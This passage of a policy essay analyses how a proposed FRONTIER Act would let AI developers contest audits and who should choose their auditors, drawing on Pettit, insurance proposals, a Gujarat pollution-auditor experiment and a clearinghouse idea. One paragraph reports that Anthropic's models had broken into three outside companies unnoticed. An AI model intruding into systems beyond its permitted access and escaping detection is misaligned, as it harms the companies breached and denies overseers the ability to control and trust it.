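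In one respect the bill treats developers better than current law does. It makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official restricted its model for that reason in any other way. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, it didn't have to offer a hearing like the one in section 8. Officials could still avoid section 8, however, by giving a different reason for the restriction.

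### An appeal that leaves the standard untouched

Even a successful appeal might not give Larkfield what it wants. Suppose an auditor finds an eight-month gap between outside tests, and Larkfield proves that the gap was only five months. Larkfield wins, but the rule still requires tests every six months. If its real complaint is that six months is a foolish interval, the appeal hasn't resolved it. Similarly, in the Fox case, the Court threw out the findings against the broadcasters but left the regulator's policy in place.

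Critics make a similar point about Pettit's theory as a whole. *Freedom and political form* argues that Pettit leaves out "the people" as an actor that can transform democracy. Editors can correct only what someone else has chosen to write.

Part of the answer is that people can contest standards as well as audit verdicts. The Under Secretary would have to make the FRONTIER Act's regulations under the ordinary federal procedure, which lets anyone petition an agency to change a rule. The Under Secretary would also have to review the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks every year. So Larkfield could fail an audit in March, accept the consequences, and argue for a better rule by the autumn. It might make a better argument than it would have made during the drafting, because it would have seen the rule in operation. A start-up founded after the drafting ended could also argue for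 changes this way.

The methods that an IVO proposes in its licence application are harder to contest. Under the bill, officials must approve them but need not invite public comment, even though the methods may determine whether a developer passes. Larkfield could complain to the Under Secretary, but nobody would have to respond. Contestation can make up for Larkfield's absence from the drafting only if it extends to these methods.

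Contestation can't fully replace authorship. Pettit keeps elections as well, because somebody has to write the text before anyone can edit it. But he treats the people as a whole as the author. No single citizen writes the law, and each has to rely on being able to challenge it. A developer's owners and staff are in the same position. They share in authorship as voters and, as a company, have a claim to a fair hearing.

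### Who chooses the auditor

Larkfield also needs an auditor with no grudge against it, since a hostile one would wrong it by costing it sales over faults it doesn't have. Its neighbours need the auditor not to be trying to please Larkfield, because leniency would wrong them by letting them believe that someone has properly checked the danger.

The FRONTIER Act guards mainly against leniency. An IVO must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and disclose its funding. The bill doesn't expressly require independence from the government or from groups that campaign against AI, though officials could add this when they define conflicts of interest. Larkfield has a simpler protection, because it would choose its own IVO and could avoid any that seemed hostile, though unfortunately it could also avoid the strict ones.

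*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay by the legal think tank Institute for Law and AI, argues that letting developers select and pay independent verification organizations (IVOs) is a basic flaw because it gives the verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would lose its own money, whereas a lenient IVO might lose nothing. The IVO model is spreading beyond Congress, and Connecticut has created a pilot scheme under which the state may approve up to five IVOs.

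In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) defend the licensed market. Hadfield developed the theory behind it, and Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs. They describe how Anthropic checked its records after an incident at OpenAI and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. A company can't disclose what it hasn't detected, so outsiders have to look. They also argue that insurers have no trusted, independent basis for judging catastrophic risks. If so, compulsory insurance would need something like IVOs before it could work.

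That is a good reply to anyone who wants insurance instead of verification, but it doesn't explain why the developer should pick the verifier. The defenders' best answer is that a lenient verifier could lose its licence, but this threat works only if officials notice the leniency. Insurance also has a weakness when it comes to the largest accidents, because an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has little financial reason to care whether an accident would do $2 billion of damage or $1 trillion.

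### 473 factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

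In practice the system hardly worked. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements, and they tended to report figures just below the legal limit.

The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group carried on as before. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, with the most accurate auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

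| | Existing system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Chance |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings |
| False reports of compliance | 29% | About 6% |

Plants in the reformed system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the biggest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system was more to blame for inaccurate reports than the people working in it.

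The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. Random assignment might achieve little without the repeat measurements, since a plant could still bribe the auditor it was assigned.

The results should apply best to AI audits that check facts. A second auditor can confirm the date of a test or repeat 200 attacks on a model's safeguards, but can't measure whether the chance of catastrophe is really 3%. So the reforms would probably improve an audit against a developer's own framework more than an IVO's judgement that benefits outweigh risks.

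Developers may worry that auditors who no longer need their business will turn against them. There was no sign of this in Gujarat, where even auditors in the reformed system reported slightly less pollution, on average, than the colleges found. But factory auditors probably don't have strong views about whether dye works should exist, while some AI safety experts think nobody should be building frontier models.

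### A clearinghouse for auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026) proposes bringing part of this system to AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, and fees from developers that opt in would pay for it. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, so they want private auditors to do the testing under government oversight.

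If a neutral clearinghouse assigned the auditor, Larkfield could no longer choose a lenient one. If the clearinghouse drew names at random, officials couldn't pick a hostile one either, which matters to any company that has quarrelled with the government. The experience in Gujarat suggests that the clearinghouse should also repeat some of the auditors' tests.

The opt-in fees are a weakness. If Larkfield could leave and stop paying after a harsh audit, the clearinghouse would have a reason to keep Larkfield happy. Congress could fix this by making the fees compulsory.

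There are also far fewer qualified AI auditors than pollution auditors, so a random draw might produce one who had just left Larkfield or who had publicly called for its closure. In commercial arbitration, a common solution to a similar problem is to give both sides a list of candidates and let each strike out a few names. The clearinghouse could do the same with a list of accredited auditors, letting Larkfield strike out some names and a public official strike out others on the neighbours' behalf. Each side would get only a few strikes, so neither could keep refusing auditors until it found a friendly one.
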